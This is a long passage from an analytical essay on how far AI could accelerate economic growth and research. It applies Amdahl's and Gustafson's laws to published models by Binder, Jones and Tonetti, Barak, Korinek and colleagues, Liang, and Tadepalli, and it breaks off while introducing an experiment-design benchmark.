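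A settlement can make all its finished products locally without reaching full closure. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) models one that makes all of the 100 tons of products it needs each year but imports 16.1 tons of materials and spare parts to do so. Its outside share is therefore 16 percent, and its output can't exceed about six times what the supply ships can carry. Building another plant would also require about 120 tons of imported machinery.

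In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues explain that an industry can make nearly all of its own parts vastly more easily than all of them, because making chips takes heavy, sophisticated equipment. Their proposed lunar industry makes gases and crude metals from the start, but doesn't make its own chips until the fifth generation of equipment. Although chips are tiny, the industry grows so fast that sending them from Earth becomes too expensive within a few decades. An industry on Earth could wait longer before making its own chips, since delivery is cheap, but it would still need enough chip factories to supply it.

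### Which inputs are hardest to bring inside

Chip production may be harder to expand than chips' small share of machinery costs suggests. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that chip-making is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to supply, that extra money might not speed it up enough. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the capital required, but acknowledged that he had not studied them in detail and that his tables might obscure the problem by including chip-making in a larger industry. The reader's worry is reasonable, because a factory without controllers for its robots stops, however little the controllers cost. Older chips, which are easier to make, might be enough for many machines, but the AI running those machines would probably need advanced ones.

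Land is harder still, since no factory can make it, and Binder's tables of equipment and buildings leave it out. According to his figures, covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from the 18 that the world uses now. Covering one percent would supply about three times present use. A desert has room for many factories, but a machine economy that doubled every year would start to compete with other uses for land within a decade or so unless it found another source of energy.

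Permits can either delay projects or limit their number. In Binder's model, which covers delays, a two-year wait for buildings to become productive raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years when plants run around the clock. A limit on numbers would have a much larger effect. If officials approve 100 similar factories a year, the industry adds 100 a year whether it already has 200 or 20,000, so its growth is no longer exponential.

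Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, says that annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. But his estimate of four to eight months leaves out regulatory delays. Binder expects rules to slow the expansion without stopping it, because some government would accept the factories to gain wealth and military power. This is plausible for many industries, but a permissive government would still need chips, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell.

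Skilled repair may be the hardest work to automate because breakdowns vary so much. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reports that most robot demonstrations in 2026 involve machines tuned to particular tasks and settings, and that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Robots can make up for low speed by working long hours, but that doesn't help if they can't diagnose an unfamiliar fault. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant suggests that a company with working robots had spread so slowly partly because of the work needed to make robots reliable and the human labour needed to maintain them.

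Binder accepts that people may still have to do a few tasks. He calculates that if they do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. This assumes that everyone who did the other 19 tasks can do the last one. If that task is repairing robots, many will need years of training, and the economy will reach a lower limit before they finish.

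### More machines and more consumption

The stock of machines can grow rapidly without giving people more to consume. Binder's model of the transition holds household consumption at its present level while new factories produce equipment for more factories. By the fourth year the economy would be investing nearly 90 percent of its output, though he thinks no real country would hold consumption down for that long. If the economy instead reinvested half its output, he estimates that production and the supply of consumer goods would both double every 20 months.

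GDP would include both kinds of growth because it is the sum of household consumption, investment (which includes new machines), government purchases and net exports. Suppose a country spends $80 billion on consumption and $20 billion on machines, and then makes ten times as many machines. At the old prices, GDP rises from $100 billion to $280 billion, although households consume no more. If the price of a machine also falls to a tenth of what it was, machines remain a fifth of spending, and GDP measured with an index that updates its prices in small steps rises by only 58 percent. Binder therefore forecasts physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP.

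GDP does not subtract the machines that wear out, and this omission would also matter more than it does now. If an economy's solar panels lasted only a year, each year's replacements would count as new output even if the economy had no more electricity than the year before.

A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others answered that governments could use it for an arms race, which has no natural limit. Ordinary demand could also absorb a lot. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But that standard also includes services such as care and teaching. If people want these services from other people, in proportion to the goods they buy, Barak's bound still limits how much better off they become,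 even while the number of machines doubles every year.

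## What happens as the unaccelerated share shrinks

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law both use a fixed unaccelerated share, f. If AI takes over more tasks every year, f keeps falling and the ceiling on output keeps rising. Care and teaching, for example, set a ceiling only while people have to do that work themselves.

### A rising ceiling

When people and money can move between tasks, output can rise to at most f^(−1/(1−σ)) times its old level. If f falls by a factor of 1.1 a year, this ceiling rises by 10 percent a year at σ = 0. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, so the ceiling rises by a factor of 1.1², or 21 percent a year.

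Output keeps up with the ceiling only if the acceleration factor s is already large. Under Amdahl's law, the original output now costs f + (1 − f)/s, and the ceiling leaves out the second term, the cost of the accelerated tasks. The omission hardly matters while f is much bigger than 1/s. Once f is smaller than that, most of the money goes to accelerated tasks, and shrinking f further saves little. The table starts with half of all costs in slow tasks and shrinks f by a factor of 1.1 a year, at σ = 0:

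| Year | f (share of original cost) | Ceiling | Output if s stays at 10 | Output if s stays at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 19% | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 7.4% | 13.5 | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| 30 | 2.9% | 34.9 | 7.9 | 33.8 |
| 40 | 1.1% | 90.5 | 9.1 | 83.1 |

With s at 10, output grows by 7.2 percent a year in the first decade and 1.4 percent a year in the fourth, and it can never exceed 10 times its level without any speedup. Barak draws the same lesson on Windows on Theory from a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, in which productivity levels off if either f or s stops rising.

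The table overstates the speedup in one respect, because it applies the full s to each task as soon as AI takes it over. A firm normally replaces a worker with a machine when the machine has just become cheaper, so the task's own acceleration factor starts near 1. Jones and Tonetti build their study of past automation on this point. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

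### Automation since 1950

To measure how f has fallen in the United States, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge which ones machines were doing in each decade. For private business as a whole, people's share of tasks fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

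These are shares of tasks, with every task weighted equally, and the shares of cost are quite different. Workers still earned 58 percent of income in 2023 because of Baumol's cost disease.

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, a yearly fall of 1.7 percent in f raises the ceiling by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in workers' share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. The shrinking list of human tasks can therefore account for all of that growth, even if people got no better at the tasks they kept. Jones and Tonetti find this believable because they doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, are much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than the graduates of 1950.

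The next step uses total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In their model it has two sources:

Productivity growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, general improvement (including people's) was about −0.1 percent, and capital's share averaged 0.35. Machines must therefore have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people at the tasks each was doing. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry studied, and 9.5 in computer manufacturing. If a machine costs the same as a worker today, it will cost half as much as a worker in 19 years with a gap of 3.6 points, or in seven years with a gap of 9.5.

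Jones and Tonetti also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept doing the same tasks for a share of income that fell almost to zero. In Amdahl's terms, s would have risen for 73 years while f stayed fixed.

The weak point is the list of automated tasks, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate reduces the gap for private business from 3.6 points to 0.1 and, in software, implies that people improved faster than machines. The gap also depends on σ, rising from 2.2 points at σ = 0.1 to 6.2 at σ = 0.5. The finding that growth depended on automating new tasks seems more reliable than the figure of 3 points, because it fits the long fall in computers' share of income.

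### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulated a feedback loop in which a fixed share of output pays for research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They ran the model with two different histories.

In the first scenario, AI continues the past trend in private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing, where they automated 4.2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

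The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, twice the usual rate, so its calendar dates are not very informative. It is more useful for estimating how long the acceleration would take once machines in general began to improve that quickly. Even then, growth would take about two decades to reach 10 percent.

Growth keeps accelerating if the ceiling rises faster than total output, because each extra percent of output then funds research that raises the ceiling by more than a percent. If the ceiling rises more slowly than output, growth eventually settles at a steady rate. In the private business case, the ceiling rises by 2.9 percent a year (2.4 from automation and 0.5 from people improving) and output grows by 3 percent, so the ratio of the two rates is about 1. In the computer case, the ratio is about 2.

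The exact ratio for private business is 0.95, which implies that growth will settle at 19 percent a year in the very distant future. If the ratio were 0.90, the rate would be 9 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026, when they still used σ = 0.5, the ratio was 1.4 and the result was runaway growth, though only after roughly 178 years. The forecast for 2060 changed much less between the two versions, from 19 percent above trend to 13. Their model is therefore useful for forecasting the next few decades but of very little use for the next few centuries.

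### Barak's faster rates

Barak wrote on Windows on Theory in November 2025 that f might fall far more quickly. He used measurements by METR, which tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured by how long people need. He assumed that this length doubles every six months and that the fraction of an industry's tasks taking people longer than a time T is proportional to 1/T. Each doubling would then halve the share of tasks not yet automated, so an industry would go from 50 percent automated to 97 percent in two years.

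He called this assumption "very aggressive and arguably unrealistic" and suggested that a factor of 1.1 a year might be more reasonable. He added that even a steady exponential fall would break with the last 80 years, when automation advanced slowly and often lost pace. Jones and Tonetti's figures support him that automation was slow, but give less support to the claim that it often lost pace. By their count, machines took over 1.6 percent of the remaining tasks a year up to 1975, 1.9 percent up to 2000 and 1.7 percent after that, which is close to a steady exponential fall.

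| Remaining tasks automated each year | Yearly rise in ceiling, σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | Years for f to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2% | 2% | 3% | 135 |
| 4.2% (computer manufacturing) | 4% | 6% | 9% | 55 |
| 9% (Barak's factor of 1.1) | 10% | 15% | 21% | 24 |
| 75% (Barak's factor of 4) | fourfold | sevenfold | sixteenfold | 1.7 |

Even Barak's cautious rate is five times the historical one. He calculates that this rate would raise productivity tenfold within one to two decades if AI costs also keep falling.

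His faster rate has since had an informal test. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that the doubling time had shortened to about 3.6 months. By Barak's rule, the remaining tasks would now be shrinking tenfold a year. Actual use is far behind. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by mid-2026 AI had reached tasks making up 14 percent of the work people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. Barak had warned that his rule covers what AI can do and ignores how long firms take to adopt it. Most work is also messier than a test of software skills. For f to fall in a way that matters for output, AI must be able to do the tasks and firms must adopt it, and adoption is slower.

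### The case for explosive growth

Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth than any in Jones and Tonetti's first simulation. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several such predictions. Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to allow for the possibility that economies will double in the 2030s.

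The fullest argument for such rates comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who ask whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. They give three reasons to think it could. First, an economy that doubles its workers and machines should more than double its output, because everybody can use the same new ideas. Rich countries lost this advantage when their populations stopped growing with output, but they could use that output to build AI workers. Second, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks quickly would itself produce a burst of output. They also examine nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

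To show the scale of the second reason, Barak calculates that United States output would rise by about 4 percent if AI supplied the equivalent of 10 million extra workers, and by about 50 percent if it doubled the workforce. These calculations assume that each AI worker can do anything a person can, and so that f is already near zero. RAND avoids this assumption by comparing AI tools, which raise s on the tasks they assist, to AI agents, which work on their own and can remove the person from a task altogether. In its simulations for 2025 to 2045, economies that embraced agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than economies that used AI only as a tool.

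In the Asterisk debate *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu also argued from history. Growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again with industry, so another acceleration would have precedents. Countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at more than 10 percent a year, which shows that factories, roads and institutions can expand that fast. This is weaker evidence for a country at the frontier, because the countries catching up could copy methods that already worked.

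In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and exceeding 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Amdahl's law allows such fast growth for a few years even while f is still 0.7, because the ceiling limits the level of output, and growth depends on how quickly output gets there. At σ = 0.5, with workers free to move, automating 30 percent of costs allows output to double. If the doubling takes four years, output grows by 19 percent a year and then stops growing unless f falls again.

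### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In a report that the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, work out the consequences of three different speeds. They set σ at 0.5, assume the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI, and attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
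| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all people's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, compared with before | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

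The constant-elasticity formula, a simple extension of Amdahl's law, reproduces nearly all of the productivity gain in the report's three scenarios. Workers earn 60 percent of income in the model, so 30 percent of their work is 18 percent of all costs, which leaves f at 0.82. With s at 2.2, the formula gives a productivity gain of 13 percent for the extreme scenario, compared with 13.4 percent in the report. For the other two scenarios it gives 3.0 and 0.7 percent, compared with 3.1 and 0.7 percent in the report.

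The rest of the rise in GDP comes from building more machines, because AI makes capital more profitable. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been, and GDP is 32 percent higher. GDP would be only 21 percent higher if investors were slower to respond, and 43 percent higher if they supplied all the capital anyone wanted at today's returns.

Even in the extreme scenario, output is far below its ceiling. With f at 0.82, infinitely productive AI would raise productivity by 49 percent. Growth is rapid because f falls quickly, as AI's share of people's work rises from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years. That growth could not continue indefinitely, because the model has no robots and 38 percent of workers are in occupations that AI does not affect. If AI did everything else at no cost, productivity would be about 2.6 times its original level.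 At the 2030 pace of 7.3 percent a year, the economy would reach that level in about eleven years.

The report leaves out most of the feedback from AI to research. General technology is only 0.6 percent better in the extreme scenario than it would have been without AI. Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios for general readers, explains that this one would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. It would be odd if AI could redesign itself but did so little for other technology. More than one economist who reviewed a draft thought it underestimated this feedback, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

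### Five assumptions and a bet

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. Even an undergraduate textbook model can produce it with reasonable-looking numbers, because machines that replace workers remove labour as a bottleneck. But Moll and Imas doubt that the real economy meets the five conditions they argue are all necessary for double-digit growth: fast automation across the whole economy; continued high spending on whatever AI automates; buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it; no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value; and explosive technological progress because AI automates research.

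The first condition is a rapid fall in f. The second concerns demand, where Gustafson's law differs from Amdahl's, since people may shift their spending towards personal services or scarce physical goods. The fifth may not be strictly necessary, because growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent with hardly any help from research. But that figure is for a single year, and keeping growth in double digits for decades would be much harder without better technology.

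For the next 10 to 15 years, Moll and Imas consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which they call "already massive". They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before considering its growth rate. To become twice as rich in 15 years, a country must grow by 4.7 percent a year. To become ten times as rich in that time, it must grow by 16.6 percent a year, a rate that would make it a hundred times as rich after 30 years.

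They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. If growth peaked at 12 percent, they would be wrong about double digits but still win the bet. The extreme scenario would be about enough to make them lose.

Most forecasts are lower still. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023 in which AI adds 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records, and the general public. All five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, yet the median forecast in each was growth of 2.5 percent a year. The median AI company employee therefore expects less growth than the industry's best-known optimists do.

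People's growth forecasts seem to depend on how they are asked. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They then ran each person's answers through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent, about double what the public predicted when asked about growth directly. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply, or they sense obstacles that the model leaves out.

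### The last few percent

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines first take over the tasks where they have the greatest advantage over people, so the remaining tasks are the ones machines are worst at. Jones and Tonetti appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. The last few percent of tasks would then be ones that almost anybody can do but no machine does well.

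But the tasks that remain have not become noticeably harder to automate so far. People's share of tasks fell from 67 to 19 percent at a nearly constant rate of 1.7 percent a year, though keeping up that rate took a growing research effort. At that rate, their share would take another 173 years to fall from 19 percent to 1. If it shrank by Barak's factor of 1.1 each year, it would take 31 years.

Rising wages would help to shorten the tail. In the extreme scenario, pay in construction, care and other occupations that AI does not affect is 34 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while pay for desk work is 11.5 percent lower. The wages saved by a robot that could do an electrician's job, relative to those saved by software that does an accountant's, would then be about 50 percent higher than without AI.

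Jones and Tonetti consider three outcomes. In the first, people must always do some of the tasks. If that share is 5 percent and σ = 0.3, infinitely good machines raise output 3.6-fold when the output of those tasks stays the same, and 72-fold when everybody moves into them. Growth then drops to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year. In the second, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero while they keep nearly two thirds of income, as in the example from Aghion, Jones and Jones. Growth can still become very fast, because the ceiling on output rises without limit. In the third, machines do everything. In the slow simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years in all three cases, so we may not be able to tell from the next few decades of data which one is coming.

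When f is 0, the ceiling disappears, but growth is not automatically fast. If machines make everything, including more machines, output grows at this rate:

Growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

With Jones and Tonetti's starting values, 20 percent of output goes into new machines, each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. Growth is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, the same as total growth at the start of their simulation. If machines become twice as productive, growth rises to 11 percent. If people instead reinvest half of output, it rises to 15 percent. Binder's economy that doubles in about a year reinvests even more and makes mostly the kinds of equipment that reproduce fastest. Incomes become infinite in the fast simulation only because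 machines also do the research that improves them and the model contains no land, energy or raw materials that could run out.

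## AI-assisted research as a test of both laws

Research is a good test of the two laws because AI has greatly sped up some steps and barely changed others. A model can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run. Under Amdahl's law, experiments then limit progress. Under Gustafson's law, researchers with faster tools would take on more questions, which speeds up progress as long as the added questions need few extra experiments.

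### The return to better AI

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines so as to make progress as fast as possible. (Tonetti's co-author is a different economist, Charles Jones.) The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Let a be the share of research tasks that machines do, p the cost of a unit of their work, and w the cost of a unit of human work. The best the laboratory can do is

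Rate of progress = k × budget / (a·p^(1−σ) + (1 − a)·w^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

The denominator is the cost of one unit of research, and k reflects how hard new ideas are to find. Jones assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is below 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and their work costs a quarter as much as a person's. Machines then take a third of the budget, about the share of research spending in rich countries that does not go to labour. A small percentage improvement in machines speeds up progress by that percentage times their share of spending, so a 1 percent improvement speeds it up by a third of a percent.

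Each further improvement in AI speeds up progress less, because machine work gets cheaper and takes a smaller share of the budget. Making the machines a hundred times better only doubles the rate of progress, and their share of spending falls from 33 to 5 percent. Infinitely good machines would raise the rate to 2.25 times its original level.

Jones's formula for large improvements is the constant-elasticity formula used earlier for the gain to a whole economy, except that f is now people's share of research spending. With f = 2/3, Amdahl's law would put the ceiling at 1/(2/3), or 1.5. Jones identifies Amdahl's law with σ = 0.5, which is correct if the laboratory cannot shift spending between machines and people. If it can use the money it saves on machines to pay for more human work, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 1.5 squared, or 2.25.

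Even that overstates AI's effect, because much of the non-labour third is spent on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, infinitely good AI raises the rate of progress by 44 percent.

Jones bases his value of σ partly on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they measured what happens when the people on a team vary, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also argues that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even at σ = 1, progress speeds up by only 20 percent when a task that accounts for 1 percent of research costs becomes a hundred million times cheaper.

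### What a tenfold gain would take

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster, roughly the low end of the Industrial Revolution's effect on economic growth. AI could reach that speed by taking over more of the tasks people do now, getting better at all the tasks it does, or both. The table applies his formula to the laboratory above, where machines start with half the tasks and a third of the budget.

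| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Improvement in machines needed, σ = 0.5 | Improvement needed, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | impossible | impossible |
| 40% | impossible | 385 times |
| 60% | 116 times | 20 times |
| 80% | 11 times | 6 times |
| 100% | 4.4 times | 3 times |

At σ = 0.5, AI must take over a little more than half of people's research tasks before a tenfold gain is possible. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore fall short of that gain if more than half of those tasks had to happen away from a computer. Beyond that threshold, AI can be less capable if it takes over more tasks. Going from 60 to 80 percent of tasks reduces the improvement needed by a factor of ten.

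These are gains in the rate of progress at the moment AI improves. If ideas get harder to find, as Jones thinks they do for the economy as a whole, some of the gain later wears off. Suppose that, with a constant research budget, a technology's growth rate halves each time the technology becomes twice as good. If AI makes progress 2.25 times as fast, the growth rate returns to its old level once the technology is 2.25 times better.

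A tenfold gain in one field also produces much less than a tenfold gain for the economy. Slow tasks hold back progress within each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy through Baumol's cost disease, a combination Jones calls "double bottlenecks". Suppose people initially spend half their money on products whose technology AI improves by 10 percent a year, and half on products whose technology improves by 1 percent. Total growth starts at 5.5 percent a year. At σ = 0.5, with workers free to move, it falls to 3.7 percent after 20 years and about 2 percent after 50.

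Jones calculates that smaller gains could still have a large effect over time. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would rise about 50-fold in 150 years, compared with about 15-fold at 1.8 percent. This 44 percent increase in the growth rate equals the gain from infinitely good AI that does half of the non-labour tasks.

### Human effort that grows with the job

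Jones's model does not explain why some tasks stay with people. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, proposes that people remain necessary wherever an AI agent cannot guess what they want. He treats a job as a series of E decisions, of which a fraction ν are novel in this sense. A person has to explain the novel decisions, divide up the work, check the results and correct mistakes:

Human effort = (ν + c) × E

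Here c is the effort each decision takes, excluding explaining. A better agent lowers ν and c, but doubling the size of a job still doubles the human effort unless both fall to zero.

In one of Liang's simulations, a tenth of the decisions are novel, and the agent gets 95 percent of routine decisions right but only 30 percent of novel ones. If explaining one novel decision counts as one unit of effort, the person spends 0.38 units per decision: 0.10 on explaining, 0.05 on checking and 0.23 on correcting mistakes. Liang chose these values and says the simulations illustrate his assumptions but do not prove them. They suggest that correcting an agent's mistakes can take people more time than explaining what they want.

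Liang applies both laws by name, treating the novel fraction as the slow share in Amdahl's law. He reads Gustafson's law as advice to use agents on more routine problems in the same time, which makes fuller use of existing knowledge without advancing it. But in Liang's model human effort grows in proportion to the job, so workload growth cancels out of the speedup, as in the example of a hundred bridges that needed a hundred surveys. Under his formula, Gustafson's law applies only to added work that contains nothing novel and that nobody has to check.

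Liang uses Amdahl's law to explain Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in five to ten years. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and 10 percent consists of insights that each depend on the last, the overall speedup cannot exceed 10, so a century of progress takes at least ten years. The law fits the forecast less closely than he suggests. He considers a tenfold speedup of the routine work plausible, but that would make the overall speedup only 5.3, and the century would take 19 years. Finishing in five years would require an overall speedup of 20, twice the maximum. The 90 percent figure is also an assumption.

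The model rests on five assumptions:

| Liang's assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One instruction can settle many later decisions |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | Agents guess some novel decisions correctly, but effort still grows with the job |
| Somebody has to inspect the output | Tests or proof checkers can take over the checking |
| People know what they want before they start | They also have to react to results as the work goes on |
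| The agent does not learn during the job | Novel decisions become rarer as the job continues |

Progress in mathematics has mainly challenged the assumption about inspection. A computer can check a formal proof of any length, and people can state a famous conjecture in a few lines, so human effort need not grow with the length of the proof. Liang allows for such cases, where people can state the goal completely and a machine can check the result, but thinks they are rarer than most people discussing AI assume. He also says AI is likely to be mediocre at advancing the frontier of knowledge. That was already doubtful by November 2026, when AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

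### More capable AI and cheaper AI

AI research is the field where progress could feed back on itself, because better AI can help make still better AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI asks whether that feedback could keep accelerating if a company added no computers or researchers. He distinguishes capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, which is how much research AI delivers per unit of computing on those tasks. A more efficient model is therefore like a larger staff.

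Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and σ is 0.5. The table gives its research output, measured by how many researchers it would need to produce as much without AI:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Computing equal to 1,000 researchers | Computing equal to 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 396 |
| 90% | 1,099 | 5,525 |
| 99% | 1,100 | 10,100 |

When AI can do half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output by only 9 percent, because the human tasks are already the bottleneck. With computing equal to 1,000 researchers, raising AI's share of tasks from 90 to 99 percent adds almost nothing, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks and the company still has the equivalent of only 1,100 workers. Output rises a great deal only if AI becomes both more capable and more efficient.

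For the loop to accelerate without limit, each doubling of accumulated research has to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling that human tasks set. Tadepalli estimates these returns from recent history. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete. He estimates that each doubling of that length automates 60 percent of the remaining work. After removing the part of the trend due to more computing, he gets a return of 3.45.

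Both returns exceed 1, but the estimate for efficiency is barely above 1 and very uncertain, since published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten or more. When Tadepalli drew values at random from plausible ranges, the loop kept accelerating in 49 percent of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. The return on capability is further above 1. It is based on METR's trend since 2023, and the slower trend since 2019 would still give about 2.3.

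He warns against reading 49 percent as a probability. The model also counts only the computing that runs AI workers, not the computing that experiments need. This is a serious gap for Amdahl's law, since experiments may be the slowest step in AI research.

### More tokens and more experiments

OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than they did a year or two ago, but the number of experiments they run has grown much less. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) used per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the relationship was steady, each doubling of tokens came with about 7 percent more experiments.

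OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports the general picture. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher by use was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but computing capacity had also grown significantly, so AI may not have caused all of that increase.

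Token use is the wrong acceleration factor for Amdahl's law because it measures how much AI the researchers use, and somebody who runs ten agents on one problem uses ten times the tokens without necessarily finishing ten times sooner. Using 124 as the factor gives an f of 62 percent, but that estimate is therefore unreliable. Researchers also use agents to watch training runs and fix faults, which can improve an experiment without adding to the count. The comparison is good evidence that token use greatly overstates progress, but it is little help in estimating f.

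Other OpenAI figures suggest which steps are slow. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still chose the priorities. The company also expects computing to become a more important limit as AI removes others. In August, security restrictions reduced the chips assigned to its Astra models by 59 percent in a week. Increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of the drop, so researchers evidently had other work waiting for chips.

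Naam's title raises the question of whether more agents can get around such limits. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner expected computing fleets to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. Naam argues that extra agents mainly add speed, and that their usefulness on harder problems levels off quickly. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more wasted and repeated work as companies add agents and computing power. The main counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Many people attribute it to a swarm of 10,000 agents, but one success doesn't show how much using that many agents helped compared with using slightly fewer.

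Coordination is one reason for the levelling off. In Liang's model of a team, each person has to coordinate their work with everyone else's, and agents increase the amount of work to coordinate. When agents make each person ten times as productive, the best team for one large project shrinks from 100 people to 18, and the project finishes only 1.8 times faster. These numbers again depend on parameter values that Liang chose.

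Some steps also have to happen in sequence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that self-improvement can increase ability without limit in a finite time only if the time for each round falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose every round doubles AI's ability and the first takes six months. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, ability passes any limit within a year. If no round can take less than a month, because training a model takes that long, ability eventually doubles once a month. That would still be very fast, but more agents could not make it faster unless they found a way to shorten training.

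### Getting more from each experiment

AI can speed up the slow step itself by choosing better experiments, so researchers need fewer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

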